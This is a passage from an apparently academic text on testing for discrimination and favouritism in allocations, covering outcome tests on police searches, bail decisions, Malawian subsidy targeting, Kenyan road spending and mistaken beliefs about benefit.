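Comparing admission rates as well does not always solve the problem. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine police who search 71 per cent of red drivers and 64 per cent of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39 per cent and 44 per cent of those searches. The officers could be harder on red drivers, searching them when the chance of finding something is at least 30 per cent, but blue drivers only when it is at least 35 per cent. The same figures could also come from officers who are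 harder on blue drivers, with a bar of 25 per cent for them and still 30 per cent for red drivers, provided the blue drivers' chances are more widely spread.

### Estimating the bars from many police departments

The *threshold test* of Simoiu and colleagues estimates the bars and the spread of risk together. It assumes that officers correctly judge how likely a stopped driver is to be carrying contraband, and search if that chance exceeds a bar that depends on the driver's race and the police department. Each race in each department has three unknowns: the average chance, how widely the chances are spread, and the bar. The records provide only two figures, the search rate and the share of searches that find something.

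With four racial groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates. The researchers assume that the average and the spread are each a combination of one term for race and one for department. This replaces 800 of the unknowns with 206, leaving 606, which is few enough to estimate. The drawback is that the model requires race to shift the risks in the same way in every department.

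They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Driver | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

A search is a burden, so a lower bar for searching a group means worse treatment. Searches of Black and white drivers found contraband almost equally often, but the estimated bar was a 15 per cent chance of finding contraband for white drivers and 7 per cent for Black drivers. If finding contraband is worth the same whoever carries it, officers acted as though searching a white driver were 15 ÷ 7 = 2.1 times as burdensome as searching a Black driver. This ratio is imprecise, because the 95 per cent interval for the Black drivers' bar runs from 3 to 10 per cent.

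In Raleigh, the two methods gave opposite answers. Officers searched 4 per cent of Black drivers and 2 per cent of white drivers, and found contraband in 16 per cent and 13 per cent of those searches. By success rates alone, officers appeared biased against white drivers. The threshold test estimated that they searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was above 6 per cent, but white drivers only when it was above 9 per cent, indicating bias against Black drivers. In the fitted model, Black drivers were four times as likely as white drivers to have a chance of carrying contraband above 20 per cent, which raised the success rate of searches of Black drivers.

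Simoiu and colleagues prefer the threshold test here partly because bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research. That is a weak reason, since the test is meant to check such beliefs. Their better evidence is that stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches usually succeed more often than others.

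The gap between the bars remained when they counted only searches based on probable cause, a stricter legal standard. They also checked the method by replacing race with the day of the week and the season, and found only small differences, as expected. But the records do not show what officers suspected, and a lower bar for searching Black drivers might not be discriminatory if officers suspected them of more serious crimes.

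### A test that needs only two rates

Goel later criticised the threshold test as sensitive to the exact form of the model. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a method that does not model the risks. Under their rule, we would conclude that the clinic sets a higher bar for group B than for group A only if it admits a smaller share of B and B's recipients also gain more on average.

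The rule requires that, among applicants who would gain a given amount, the share belonging to B either never falls or never rises as that amount increases. Statisticians call this the *monotone likelihood ratio property*.

To see why the rule works, suppose B's bar is no higher than A's. If B's share rises with the gain, B's members tend to gain more, so the clinic admits at least as large a share of them as of A's. If B's share falls with the gain, B's members tend to gain less, even among applicants above any given bar, so B's recipients cannot have the higher average gain. One of the two signs is missing in each case, so when both appear, B's bar must be higher.

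In the example with a common bar of 5 days, suppose applicants' gains are spread evenly from 0 to 6 days in one group and from 0 to 15 days in the other. The clinic admits 17 per cent of the first group and 67 per cent of the second. The group with the higher average gain also has the higher admission rate, so the test is inconclusive and the analyst avoids making a false accusation.

The example of the red and blue drivers shows how the test can fail. Officers search red drivers more often and with less success, so an analyst would conclude that red drivers face the lower bar. This conclusion is wrong in the case where blue drivers face the lower bar and their chances are much more widely spread, which violates the condition. The test is therefore risky when decision-makers can judge one group much more easily than another.

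Gaebler and Goel checked the condition using data on loans, law students' bar exams, reoffending and police stops, and found that it held approximately. They had to estimate the risks from incomplete information, so this evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. In simulations based on the same data, when the test gave an answer, it was almost always right.

They then applied it to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. In 33 agencies, officers searched Black people more often than white people but found contraband in a smaller share of those searches, which implies a lower threshold for searching Black people. The same was true of Hispanic people in 32 agencies, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive.

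The rule gives the same result as the threshold test for Black and Hispanic drivers when applied to the North Carolina averages, but it is inconclusive for Asian drivers. It is also inconclusive for Black drivers in Raleigh. The rule shows only which group's bar is higher, so it cannot provide a welfare weight.

### Using the assignment of cases to decision-makers

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, looked for the marginal cases directly. Bail judges in the United States decide whether defendants wait for their trial at home or in jail. The courts they studied assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The marginal defendants are those whom a lenient judge releases but a slightly stricter judge would detain.

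The same design could measure marginal benefits at the clinic. Suppose two nurses decide on admissions, and a computer assigns each applicant to one of them at random. The table shows the average number of pain-free days a month for each nurse's applicants, including those she turned away.

| Applicants | Strict nurse admits | Lenient nurse admits | Average days, strict nurse | Average days, lenient nurse |
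|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Moderate cases | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 16.0 | 16.6 |

Among 100 severe cases, the lenient nurse's ten extra admissions are associated with 0.4 × 100 = 40 extra days, or 4 days per extra patient. For moderate cases, it is 60 ÷ 10 = 6 days per extra patient. The ratio of the weights is again 1.5, and the clinic did not need a separate trial.

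The calculation assumes that the nurses affect patients' pain only by admitting them or turning them away. It also assumes that the lenient nurse would admit everyone the strict nurse admits, a condition economists call *monotonicity*. If the lenient nurse is also better at spotting who will benefit, some of the 40 extra days come from choosing different patients rather than admitting more. If the nurses differ widely in leniency, some of the ten extra patients are not close to either nurse's bar, so the inframarginality problem partly remains.

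Monotonicity is doubtful for judges. Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, reports that bail judges in New York City seem to vary considerably in how well they predict misconduct. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, therefore allow judges to differ in skill, which requires extra assumptions about how these differences are distributed.

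They also asked more broadly whether judges release white and Black defendants at the same rate when they would behave the same way if released. By this standard, discrimination accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in release rates. Some of it was racial bias, and some was *statistical discrimination*, the use of race to predict misconduct. An outcome test cannot detect statistical discrimination based on accurate predictions. For example, a clinic that uses age to predict benefit may turn away an older patient who would have gained a lot, even though it gives old and young the same weight. Finding equal weights therefore does not show that people who would benefit equally had an equal chance of a place.

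Hull describes an extreme case from Texas, where state troopers passed the marginal test although they searched minority drivers more often. The typical trooper seemed to pick drivers to search almost at random within each race, so the marginal driver was no different from the average one. Passing the test is poor evidence that officers apply the same bar to each race when they do not seem to apply one.

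### When the bar varies within a group

Canay and colleagues argue that comparing marginal outcomes can mislead even if the analyst knows them perfectly. The test was derived by assuming that everyone in a group gets the same weight and therefore faces the same bar, but real decision-makers may also care about traits the analyst cannot see.

Suppose the clinic gives parents of young children 1.5 times the weight of other patients and ignores severity. With a cost of 6 per place, it admits parents who would benefit by at least 4 days and other patients who would benefit by at least 6. Suppose also that parents make up four-fifths of the marginal severe cases but only one-fifth of the marginal moderate cases. The average marginal benefit is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 days for severe cases and 5.6 days for moderate cases. The analyst would report that severe cases have 5.6 ÷ 4.4, or about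 1.3, times the weight of moderate ones, although severity has no effect on the weights.

This can happen even if parents are equally common in both groups. Whether it does depends on how many patients in each group would gain about 4 days and how many would gain about 6. Canay and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions, the marginal comparison can come out in either direction, or show no difference, whether or not the decision-maker is biased.

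They show that the test works if the bar depends only on the decision-maker, the group and traits the analyst has recorded. If the clinic's records show who has children, the analyst can compare severe and moderate cases separately among parents and among other patients. For bail, if the analyst has not recorded a defendant's accent, family or job, the condition requires that judges consider it only as a guide to misconduct.

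If this restriction holds, the misconduct rate of judges' marginal defendants must rise as the judges become more lenient, which can be tested against data. In the first version of their paper, Canay and colleagues noted that the estimates in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* looked flat for Black defendants and perhaps falling for white ones. The estimates are noisy, but they give little support to a single bar for each race. The equivalent test for the clinic is whether marginal benefit falls as nurses become more lenient.

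Arnold, Dobbie and Yang later changed their definition of bias in an unpublished correction. Hull defends the test by defining decision-makers as biased whenever they don't rank people by an accurate prediction of the outcome they are supposed to pursue. Under this definition, a clinic that favours parents should fail, because it is not only trying to maximise pain-free days. A clinic may also fail because it has false beliefs about who benefits.

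Hull also objects that Canay and colleagues have to specify what the decision-maker knows. Suppose the nurses never read the patients' sleep diaries. They expect two patients to gain 5 days each, while a reader of the diaries would expect 3 for one and 7 for the other. The nurses apply the same bar of 5 days to everybody. But their bar seems to vary from patient to patient when it is measured against the predictions from the diaries, so the test would count as uninformative. Hull thinks such nurses should pass, since their predictions are accurate given what they read and their marginal recipients gain 5 days on average in each group.

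That reply works well for checking whether officials are following their mandate, but it is less useful for inferring welfare weights. Under Hull's definition, a failed test shows that the clinic is not ranking patients by accurate predictions of benefit, but it does not show that the clinic gives severe cases more weight. To conclude that, the analyst still has to argue that no unrecorded trait changes the threshold for admission.

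Another problem arises when people know the rule and respond to it. Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021) show in *Outcome Tests for Policies* that an unbiased rule-maker may then choose different marginal outcomes for different groups. Suppose a college announces its entry standard in advance, and a higher standard makes applicants from one region study harder but has no effect on those from another. The college may set different standards for the two regions even if it values all its students equally. The corrected test requires estimating how strongly each group responds to the standard, which is hard to do.

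### When the outcome is a risk or a repayment rate

Most outcome tests measure something other than the benefit to the recipient. Whether a higher outcome for one group suggests that the group is favoured or disfavoured then depends on which outcome is measured and whether the decision helps or burdens the person.

| Decision | Outcome at the margin | The favoured group has the |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a treatment | Benefit to the patient | lower benefit |
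| Making a loan | Chance of repayment | lower chance |
| Releasing a defendant | Chance of misconduct | higher chance |
| Searching a driver | Chance of finding contraband | higher chance |

The result also changes meaning, because a repayment rate measures what the lender gains. Suppose two applicants are both 90 per cent likely to repay, but the loan would raise one's income by $5,000 and the other's by $500. A lender who treats them alike is neutral about profit, but if we read the decision as an allocation of benefits, with no base value, it implies ten times as much weight on the applicant who gains less.

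The original identification problem returns with bail decisions. Suppose a judge weighs the defendant's benefit from release, multiplied by a welfare weight, against the risk to the public. If the judge accepts a risk of up to 30 per cent for one group and 20 per cent for another, the product of weight and benefit is 1.5 times as large for the first group. The judge may give that group 1.5 times the weight, or release may do its members 1.5 times as much good, perhaps because more of them have jobs to lose. The misconduct data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

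A bank can calculate a repayment rate from approved borrowers alone, because a loan it never made cannot default. Benefits are harder to measure, because patients whom the clinic turns away still have pain-free days. In the clinic's earlier trial, recent cases finished the course with more such days than long-standing cases, although they had gained only half as much. To apply Gaebler and Goel's test to benefits, the analyst would therefore need each group's average gain among recipients, not the average outcome after the course.

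### When to use this test instead of estimating all the weights

The marginal test is most useful when the record contains only yes-or-no decisions, the dispute is about two groups, and one outcome clearly matters most. It is especially attractive when the analyst can estimate the marginal benefits from near-random assignment, because neither a ranking nor a separate trial is then needed. If the question is only whether the two groups have equal weights, the analyst also doesn't need to estimate the base value.

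A points system can show who only just qualified. For PROGRESA, an analyst could compare the predicted gains of indigenous and other households that barely qualified. But those households would still differ in income, size and education, any of which might affect their weights. The two-step procedure can separate the effects of these traits, and it is the better choice when there is a full ranking, a good trial and a defensible exclusion restriction.

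If the ranking is recorded but the cut-off is not, an analyst can compare people ranked next to each other. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) warns that the person ranked higher may simply be better, so a small bias can go undetected. The problem shrinks as the list gets longer, because neighbours on the list become more alike.

With detailed records on individuals, an analyst can also use *risk-adjusted regression*, which estimates each person's risk and compares decisions about people with similar risks. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) explains why adjusting for every recorded trait is a mistake. If a bank refuses loans in certain neighbourhoods to exclude Black borrowers, an analysis that adjusts for neighbourhood will find no discrimination. In an allocation, the analyst should likewise adjust for predicted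 benefit, not for every trait the decision-maker used.

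## Comparing two goods, or two decision-makers

A single allocation reveals only the product of welfare weight and benefit, but a second allocation can remove one of the two factors. When one decision-maker hands out two goods to the same people, the same welfare weights affect both allocations, so dividing one allocation by the other cancels the weights. When two decision-makers hand out the same good, the benefits cancel instead.

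Suppose the clinic also gives away heat packs, and a pack brings any patient one pain-free day. Patients then get packs in order of their welfare weights. The course helps some patients far more than others. If the head nurse's sister-in-law comes near the top of both lists, the clinic is probably favouring her. If Marta comes near the top for the course but only halfway down for the packs, the clinic is probably responding to how much the course would help her. With no base value, a place on the course is worth w(i) × Δ(i) and a pack is worth w(i) × 1, so dividing the value of the place by the value of the pack leaves Δ(i).

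### Fertiliser and food in Malawi

*Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting* (Basurto, Dupas and Robinson, 2020) applied this idea to village chiefs in southern Malawi. The government gave each village vouchers that cut the price of fertiliser and seed by about 98 per cent. In late 2012, after a drought and a devaluation, it also gave out food worth about $72 per recipient. It intended both programmes for the poor but set no eligibility threshold, and chiefs mostly decided who got what. Chiefs inherit their position and almost never lose it, so they have little to fear from villagers who feel cheated.

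The researchers surveyed 1,559 households in 61 villages, in four rounds between 2011 and 2013. In 2014 they returned to about a third of the households and asked how much they would expect to harvest with and without fertiliser. On average, the households expected 18.5 bags with fertiliser and 3.9 bags without it, but the expected gain varied widely between farms.

In the model, the chief divides a fixed supply of each good to maximise the weighted sum of households' utilities. Household *i* has other income e(i). Fertiliser worth F(i) adds A(i) × F(i)^μ to its income, where A(i) is the household's return and μ is below 1, so each extra bag adds less than the one before. Food worth D(i) adds D(i), whichever household gets it. An extra dollar is worth (income)^(−ρ) to a household, so a higher ρ means money loses value faster as income rises.

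At the best division, the chief cannot do any good by moving a little fertiliser from household *i* to household *j*. The last dollar's worth must therefore be equally valuable in both places:

w(i) × [A(i)F(i)^μ + e(i)]^(−ρ) × A(i)F(i)^(μ−1) = w(j) × [A(j)F(j)^μ + e(j)]^(−ρ) × A(j)F(j)^(μ−1)

The condition for food is simpler, because everyone's return is 1:

w(i) × [D(i) + e(i)]^(−ρ) = w(j) × [D(j) + e(j)]^(−ρ)

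Dividing the fertiliser condition by the food condition cancels w(i) on the left and w(j) on the right:

{[A(i)F(i)^μ + e(i)] ÷ [D(i) + e(i)]}^(−ρ) × A(i)F(i)^(μ−1) = {[A(j)F(j)^μ + e(j)] ÷ [D(j) + e(j)]}^(−ρ) × A(j)F(j)^(μ−1)

Suppose two households each have $300 of other income and get the same amount of food, their returns to fertiliser are 10 and 20, ρ is 1 and μ is ½. Giving the first $36 of fertiliser and the second $81 then satisfies the equation. The first household earns 10 × √36 = $60 from its fertiliser and the second earns 20 × √81 = $180. The last dollar's worth is equally valuable to both, since 10 ÷ (6 × 360) and 20 ÷ (9 × 480) both equal 1/216.

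The model therefore predicts that the gap between the value of a household's fertiliser and the value of its food will grow with the household's return, unless ρ is very high. If the chief ignored returns, the gap would not follow this pattern. The table shows by how many dollars the gap grows when the logarithm of the expected gain rises by 1.

| Allocation in 2012 | Growth in the gap (standard error) |
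|---|---|
| Goods after households shared them | 8.16 (3.44) |
| Vouchers as first handed out | 7.01 (6.13) |
| After sharing, villages with few money or food transfers | 0.28 (6.07) |
| After sharing, villages with many transfers | 14.05 (3.94) |
| A poverty formula in place of the chiefs | 1.73 (3.14) |

In the first row, a household with twice the expected gain of another got about $5.70 more fertiliser relative to food. Food aid on its own was unrelated to the expected gain, so the pattern comes from the fertiliser.

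Chiefs told the researchers that they chose recipients by need, but judged by need alone, they did worse than a formula based on assets and other household traits. In 2012, 14.4 per cent of households got fertiliser that a ranking by food spending would have given to someone else, compared with 10.9 per cent under the formula. Some of these apparent errors were fertiliser going to farmers who could use it well, but an auditor with only those two figures might have suspected capture by the village elite.

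### How far the weights really cancel

The weights cancel from the ratio of the two conditions, but Basurto and colleagues tested a difference in dollars, and favouring a household can change that difference. In the example with $300 of other income, suppose the household with a return of 10 gets $40 of food. Raising its weight by 10 per cent raises its best amount of food to $74, but its best amount of fertiliser only from $36 to about $42, because extra fertiliser quickly becomes less productive. The amount of fertiliser minus the amount of food falls by about $28, although the household's return has not changed.

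The data contain a hint of this. Chiefs' relatives reported about the same returns as other villagers, yet in the original vouchers their gap was $18 lower (standard error $8). The regression adjusts for kinship, so favours to relatives should not distort the main result, but favours to the chief's friends could if those friends also had unusually high or low returns.

The two conditions also hold only for households that got some of each good. Even after sharing, about 41 per cent of households got no food, and for them the condition gives only an upper limit on the weight.

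The assumption that food helps everyone alike is weaker than it sounds, because the model already lets a dollar's worth of food matter more to a poorer household. It would fail if two equally poor households benefited differently, for example because one included a frail grandmother. If that household also lacked the labour to use fertiliser well, the chief might give it more food and less fertiliser out of concern for her health, and the difference between the two allocations would look like a response to farming returns. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the relationship between food aid and returns is flat. Basurto and colleagues consider another way the assumption could fail, which is that better-fed people work more productively. They argue that this would strengthen their prediction, because fertiliser and effective labour each make the other more productive.

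Sharing makes it harder to tell whose choices the data reflect. Of the households that got a fertiliser voucher, 77 per cent shared it, and most of those said the chief had told them whom to share with. If they were right, the distribution after sharing reflects the chief's wishes better than the original allocation does. But neighbours may instead have passed the fertiliser to whoever farmed best, in which case the result reflects the villagers' choices more than the chief's. The estimate for the original vouchers is similar in size but too imprecise to settle this.

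Households can also share income after the harvest. In a village that pooled everything, a chief would give the fertiliser to the best farmers, whatever weight the chief put on each family, and could help relatives after the harvest. Basurto and colleagues therefore expected chiefs to respond more strongly to returns in villages where households gave each other more, and found that they did. The difference between the two kinds of village has a p-value of 0.04, but the estimate for villages with few transfers is so noisy that a fairly strong response there remains possible. Where households share income, the fertiliser allocation may reveal very little about who consumed the harvest, which makes it hard to infer a chief's welfare weights from it.

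The reported returns may be the weakest part of the evidence, because farmers gave them in 2014, after the allocations. A farmer who had received plenty of fertiliser may have learned to expect more from it. That would link reported returns to fertiliser received but not to food received, so comparing the two goods would not rule it out. In support of the reported returns, Basurto and colleagues found that harvests rose more with fertiliser use among farmers who reported higher returns.

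### What favouring relatives cost

About 27 per cent of the households were related to the chief. These households were 11 percentage points (about 19 per cent) more likely to get food aid than otherwise similar households. The poverty formula would have given them no such advantage.

To estimate the cost, Basurto and colleagues multiply the share of relatives by their proportional advantage and by how much richer they are:

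0.27 × 0.19 × 0.053 = 0.0027

On this estimate, nepotism made the average recipient about 0.3 per cent better off than the recipients of an impartial allocation would have been. The 0.053 is puzzling, because the study's own summary statistics show relatives spending about 5 per cent less than other villagers. If relatives did spend less, nepotism would have directed food to slightly poorer households. The effect is tiny in either case, because relatives were about as poor as everyone else and many of them got nothing. The researchers calculate that if chiefs had put relatives first wherever they could, the effect would have been 15 times as large, or about 4 per cent.

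The food condition also gives a rough idea of the extra weight on relatives, who got about $50 of food on average, after adjusting for other traits, compared with $39 for other households. The average household spent about $132 over the programme's three months. If ρ is 1, the ratio of the weights is the ratio of total resources, (132 + 50) ÷ (132 + 39), or 1.06. If ρ is 2, it is 1.13. Because food does about as much good in one poor household as in the next, a small difference in weights may be enough to produce an advantage that villagers could easily notice.

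### The same districts under different presidents

Suppose the decision-maker changes and the recipients stay the same. If a road in district *d* brings a benefit of Δ(d) whoever is president, the old president values it at w₁(d) × Δ(d) and the new one at w₂(d) × Δ(d). Dividing the second value by the first leaves w₂(d) ÷ w₁(d), the factor by which the district's weight changed.

This comparison also controls for any general priority that both presidents share. A president's death does not suddenly make a district poorer, so extra weight on poor districts cannot explain a sudden shift in spending unless the successor cares more about poverty.

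Kenya is a good place to try this, because colonial administrators drew district borders along ethnic lines and all but three of the 41 districts had a clear ethnic majority. Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues (*The Value of Democracy*, 2015) collected road spending for every district from 1963 to 2011. They divided each district's share of national road spending by its share of the population, so a value of 1 means spending in proportion to population. Districts that shared the president's ethnicity received about twice their share of spending. They also received almost five times their share of new paved roads, according to old Michelin maps, which do not depend on government accounts.

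When Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, died in 1978, Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, succeeded him. Spending in Kalenjin districts rose from about half to nearly three times their share, while spending in Kikuyu districts dropped. The next table shows how far each group's spending differed from that of districts belonging to neither group. A value of 1 means an extra amount equal to the national average per person.

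| Years | President | Political system | Kikuyu districts | Kalenjin districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–1969 | Kenyatta (Kikuyu) | Multi-party | −0.44 | −0.57 |
| 1970–1978 | Kenyatta | One-party | 0.96 | −0.17 |
| 1979–1992 | Moi (Kalenjin) | One-party | 0.66 | 1.88 |
| 1993–2002 | Moi | Multi-party | −0.88 | 0.70 |
| 2003–2011 | Kibaki (Kikuyu) | Multi-party | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Only the 0.96 and the 1.88 are statistically distinguishable from zero. Each belongs to the president's own group under one-party rule.

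The sixfold rise in road spending in Kalenjin districts implies a sixfold rise in their weight if doubling a district's spending halves the value of a further shilling. If that value falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of spending, their weight rose by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Burgess and colleagues do not estimate how quickly the value falls, so the size of the change in weights remains open.

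The benefit of a new road could have changed in 1978. Kikuyu districts had just had years of heavy construction, so an impartial president might have chosen to build elsewhere, but would have had no obvious reason to favour Kalenjin districts over the rest of the country. Districts belonging to neither group, where most Kenyans lived, got less than their share throughout the one-party years.

Burgess and colleagues also checked whether the favoured districts were simply better places to build roads. They ranked 1,155 possible connections between towns by population divided by distance, then added the highest-ranked ones to a hypothetical network until it was as long as the roads Kenya had paved. Districts sharing the president's ethnicity got no statistically detectable advantage in this network. Their estimated advantage was 0.67 times the national average, which is imprecise (standard error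 1.03) but well below the 3.71 in the real network. The results also held when the districts around Nairobi, those along the main highway, and the former settler farmlands were excluded.

Under pressure from foreign donors and domestic opponents, Moi legalised other parties, and in 1992 Kenya held its first multi-party elections since the 1960s. Moi won and stayed in power for another ten years, but the advantage of Kalenjin districts shrank. Burgess and colleagues conclude that favouritism disappears under democracy. This is a little too strong, because in the multi-party years the president's districts still got an estimated 40 per cent more road spending than their share and nearly three times their share of new paved roads. Neither excess is statistically significant, but the estimates don't rule out some remaining favouritism.

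The implied weights describe the government's choices under its constraints, so they can shift while the person in charge stays the same. Moi's feelings about his own group presumably did not change when he legalised the opposition. In the model of Burgess and colleagues, presidents do not care about their own group at all. They want to keep as much tax money as possible, but they need their group's support to stay in office. So they tax everyone heavily and give their own group just enough roads to keep it from preferring a president from the other group, who would treat it worse. An auditor would find a high weight on the president's group, although the president values its support only as a means of staying in power.

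### Leaders' birthplaces around the world

Few countries have records as good as Kenya's, so other researchers use satellite images of light at night to measure economic activity. In *Regional Favoritism* (2014), Hodler and Raschky compared 38,427 regions in 126 countries between 1992 and 2009. A region was about 4 per cent brighter while a leader born there was in power, which they translate into about 1 per cent more GDP. In countries with weak political institutions, the figures were about 30 per cent for light and 9 per cent for GDP. To check whether leaders just came from regions that were already doing well, they also looked at regions shortly before someone born there took power and after that leader had left. The extra light took a few years to appear and did not last after the leader left power.

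Later studies confirm the pattern. De Luca, Hodler and colleagues (2018), in *Ethnic Favoritism*, found 7 to 10 per cent more light in leaders' ethnic homelands. *Favoritism by the governing elite* reports about 7 per cent more light in ministers' birthplaces and finds no sign that people moving there explained the difference. Düben, Hodler and Raschky (2026), in *Regional Favoritism*, repeated the original analysis with new data on lights and birthplaces, covering many more countries and years, and again found more light in leaders' home regions.

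The timing is less settled. Bora (2025), in *Birthplace Favoritism Revisited*, used sharper satellite data from 2012 onwards and found that the extra light appears as soon as a leader takes office and persists after the leader leaves. If that is right, part of the argument needs revision, because persistent light could come from a region that was growing anyway, as well as from new roads and power lines that outlast the government that built them. Light that came and went with the leader would be hard to explain any other way.

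Another drawback of light is that it measures outcomes in a region, which depend on both how much the region received and how well people there used it. A leader who sent home no more money than before, but spent it more wisely, would also make the region brighter. Kenya's budget records do not have this problem, because they show the allocation directly.

Bommer, Dreher and Perez Alvarez (2022), in *Home bias in humanitarian aid*, also looked at allocations directly, using reports from the US office that pays for disaster relief. They found that substantially more aid arrived when a natural disaster hit the birth region of the recipient country's leader. Leaders cannot choose where an earthquake strikes, so the need for aid should not depend on whether it hits their home region. But they may learn sooner and in more detail what their home region needs.

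### When leaders know their own people better

Better information about a group can look like favour towards it. Suppose the clinic's head nurse gives everyone the same weight but knows exactly how much each relative would gain from the course. Half the relatives would gain 8 days and half would gain 2. The nurse knows only that strangers gain 5 days on average. If places are so scarce that the minimum expected gain for admission is 6 days, half the relatives get in and no strangers do. If the minimum is 4 days, every stranger gets in but still only half the relatives do. Better information about a group therefore helps it when the good is scarce and can hurt it when the good is plentiful.

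The information explanation seems to be right for Indian bank lending. *Cultural proximity and loan outcomes* (Fisman, Paravisini and Vig, 2017) studies a bank that regularly moved its loan officers between branches, so borrowers sometimes had an officer of their own religion or caste and sometimes did not. When they did, they got more credit and had to put up less collateral. They also repaid better, whereas the outcome test predicts that the extra loans would have gone bad more often if officers had been doing favours. Repayment remained better even after the officer had left, so pressure from the officer cannot be the whole explanation. Loan sizes also varied more within the officer's group, as one would expect if officers were better at telling good borrowers from bad ones in their own group.

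Basurto and colleagues looked for the same sign in Malawi. If chiefs favoured relatives only because they knew which of them were poor, food and fertiliser should have matched need more closely among relatives than among non-relatives, but they did not. Fertiliser, if anything, matched need less closely among relatives, and recent shocks such as crop disease made no more difference to relatives' chances than to other people's. They admit that they cannot rule out the information explanation, but nepotism fits their data better.

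In Kenya, the best evidence against the local-knowledge explanation is that the Kalenjin districts' advantage shrank after 1992. Moi had legalised the opposition, but he knew those districts as well as before. Local knowledge could explain the change only if the new political constraints also stopped him from using it, perhaps by pushing him towards equal spending per person.

Asatryan, Baskaran and colleagues (2024), in *Favoritism and Firms*, tested the explanation with surveys of companies in low- and middle-income countries. While a leader was in office, firms near the leader's birthplace had 14 per cent higher sales and 8 per cent more employees than other firms. They also produced more per worker, as one might expect if leaders knew where money would do the most good. But only firms selling to local customers grew, not those whose goods compete with products from elsewhere, and management,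 exports and research did not improve. The gains faded almost immediately after the leader left. This pattern looks more like a temporary flow of public money than well-informed investment, though the evidence comes from changes of leader in only 25 countries.

The estimated loss to the national economy was small, at 0.07 per cent of output, mainly because the leaders' regions were about as productive as the rest of the country. As with the Malawian chiefs' relatives, the loss from favouring a group depends on how much its members differ from the people who miss out, so a small loss is poor evidence that the favouritism was weak.

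A mistaken belief is harder to rule out than good information. A president who sincerely but wrongly thinks that roads do more good in their home region will build them there, and that building will stop when the president leaves office, without having produced better results. Spending would follow the president's home region just as it would under favouritism. Dividing one president's choices by another's doesn't rule this out, because the benefit cancels only if both presidents judge it to be the same.

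## Separating values from mistaken beliefs about benefit

Decision-makers act on the benefit they expect, but analysts usually measure the benefit that occurred. If an official is wrong about who gains most, the weights inferred from the allocation can differ greatly from those the official meant to apply.

Suppose an official has one place on the back-pain course and gives patients A and B equal weight. A would gain 2 pain-free days and B would gain 4, but the official believes the reverse and picks A. An analyst with good trial data concludes that A's welfare weight is at least twice B's. Using the official's own figures, the choice implies only that A's weight is at least half of B's, which is consistent with equal weights.

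A full ranking of many such patients can make the error larger. With equal weights and no base value, the official values a place at 4 for every patient like A and at 2 for every patient like B. An analyst who recovers these values and divides them by the true benefits gets weights of 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, and reports that patients like A count four times as much. In general, when there is no base value,

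implied weight = actual weight × (believed benefit ÷ true benefit)

If the official overestimates everyone's benefit by the same proportion, the error cancels when we compare two weights. Errors distort the comparison only if the official is more wrong about some people than others. With a base value, even a shared error matters, because an official who expects every gain to be twice its real size will seem to care twice as much about pain-free days, relative to the base value, as they really do. Collecting more decisions doesn't help, because the official makes the same mistake in each.

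### Three explanations for the same gap

Economists who study discrimination have the same problem. They traditionally explain unequal treatment by saying that an employer either dislikes hiring members of a group (taste-based discrimination) or uses group membership to predict ability (statistical discrimination). They usually assume that these predictions are right on average. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2025) adds a third explanation, that the employer has false beliefs about the group, and shows that all three can lead to identical decisions.

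In their model, an employer cannot see an applicant's ability, but sees a test score that equals ability plus random error. The employer's best estimate of ability is a weighted average of the score and the average ability the employer expects in the applicant's group. In one of their numerical examples, the score gets a weight of 0.8 and the group average gets 0.2. The employer hires anyone whose estimated ability reaches a certain bar, so the lowest score that gets an applicant hired is

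required score = 1.25 × bar − 0.25 × believed group average

For group M, the bar is 6 and the employer believes the average is 5, so applicants need a score of 6.25. Suppose we observe that applicants from group F need 6.75. The table shows four employers who would all require that score.

| Employer | Bar for group F | Believed average of group F | Required score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher bar, same expectations | 6.4 | 5 | 6.75 |
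| Higher bar, lower expectations | 6.3 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Same bar, much lower expectations | 6 | 3 | 6.75 |
| Lower bar, extremely low expectations | 5.8 | 2 | 6.75 |

The last employer favours group F but still turns away more of its members than an employer who treated the groups alike would. An *isodiscrimination curve*, as Bohren and colleagues call it, plots every combination of bar and belief that leads to the same required scores. Researchers often send employers identical CVs under names that suggest different groups. With enough data, such a study can show which curve an employer is on, but not where on it.

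Beliefs about the test can also produce the gap. An employer who thinks group F's scores are less reliable will rely more on the group's average. This makes it harder for members of the group to get hired when the bar is above that average, as it is here, and easier when the bar is below it.

Suppose an analyst now learns that the true average of group F is 4.5. If the analyst assumes that the employer knows this, only the second row of the table fits, and the employer seems to set the bar 0.3 higher for group F. That conclusion is wrong for the employer in the third row, because the whole gap comes from a false belief. It understates the bias of the employer in the first row, who raised the bar by 0.4 but also overestimated the group. The outcome test also assumes that the employer's beliefs are accurate.

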